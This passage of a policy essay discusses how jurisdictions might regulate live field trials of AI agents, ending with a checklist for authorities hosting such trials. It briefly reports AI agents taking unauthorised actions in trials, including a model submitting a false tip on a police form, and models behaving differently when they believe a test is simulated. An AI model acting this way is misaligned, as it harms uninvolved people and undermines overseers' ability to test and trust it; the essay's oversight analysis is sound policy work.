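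Moving the whole operation would be much more costly. The developer would need engineers and enough computing capacity to run its best models, somewhere it trusted to be secure. Its customers would still be concentrated in large markets, which can set conditions on what is sold there. These factors kept much car testing in California, and they are probably stronger for the leading AI companies. They are weaker for a small company that rents a model and servers, or downloads a model and runs it anywhere.

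Renaming a test is easier than moving it to another jurisdiction, and a developer may be able to avoid a duty by describing a trial as an evaluation, internal use or a preview for selected customers. Contractors also complicate oversight, because the July incidents at Anthropic all began in test environments that another company had built. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose that company for lax checks, but a rule that covered only developers' own tests would encourage other developers to seek out contractors with lax checks.

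### What early limits would cost

Strict limits on field trials could keep developers from finding faults before many people are exposed to them. OpenAI let a few of its staff use a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it learned. If it had relied on the earlier tests, those failures might first have appeared when more people were using the model.

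A further invented example shows how much this learning might be worth. If the developer releases its agent to ten million users without fixing the fault, and each agent takes 20 actions a day, the same rate produces 200 incidents a day. The trial's 18 incidents would then occur about every two hours. If the trial finds the fault and the developer fixes it, the trial is clearly worthwhile overall, although the people harmed in it may get nothing in return.

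The AEI author argues that standards should develop from what practitioners learn, and warns that licensing could protect established companies from new ones. RANE is concerned that American limits will help Chinese competitors. Both concerns are reasonable. Limits also carry a risk for host countries, since a country that refuses every trial will depend on evidence from places with other languages and laws.

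These arguments support field trials in general more strongly than trials on people who never agreed to them. Anthropic could have given its model a copy of the police form and learned that it would submit a false tip. A copy can't show everything, because real websites change and real people reply. Models may also behave differently when they believe a test is simulated, which Anthropic thinks contributed to the July incidents. Live tests on websites whose owners have agreed would show much of what a copy can't. The developer should pay for harm to anyone else, which would also give it a reason to end the test once it has learned enough.

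### A checklist for an authority asked to host an agent trial

1. Find out who controls the model, where its servers are, and which person can stop every agent at any hour. Watch that person do it before the trial starts.
2. Get a list of the services on which the agents may change anything, with written agreement from each owner. Treat any service abroad in the same way.
3. Ask which actions a person must approve, how many each reviewer handles in a day, and how the developer checks that reviewers are paying attention.
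4. Record the model version, tools and permissions. Require approval before the developer adds a permission or changes the model.
5. Require a label that tells each website who runs the agent and how to report a problem.
6. Set a deadline, such as 24 hours after detection, for telling both the authority and the affected party about an unauthorised action, in whatever country it happened.
7. Have the developer keep complete logs where investigators can get them, and have someone independent read a random sample every week.
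8. Ask about refusals, suspensions and incidents elsewhere, including in tests that the developer called internal.
9. Require insurance that pays people outside the jurisdiction as well as residents.
10. Start with copies of websites and reversible actions, and agree in advance what result would end the trial.
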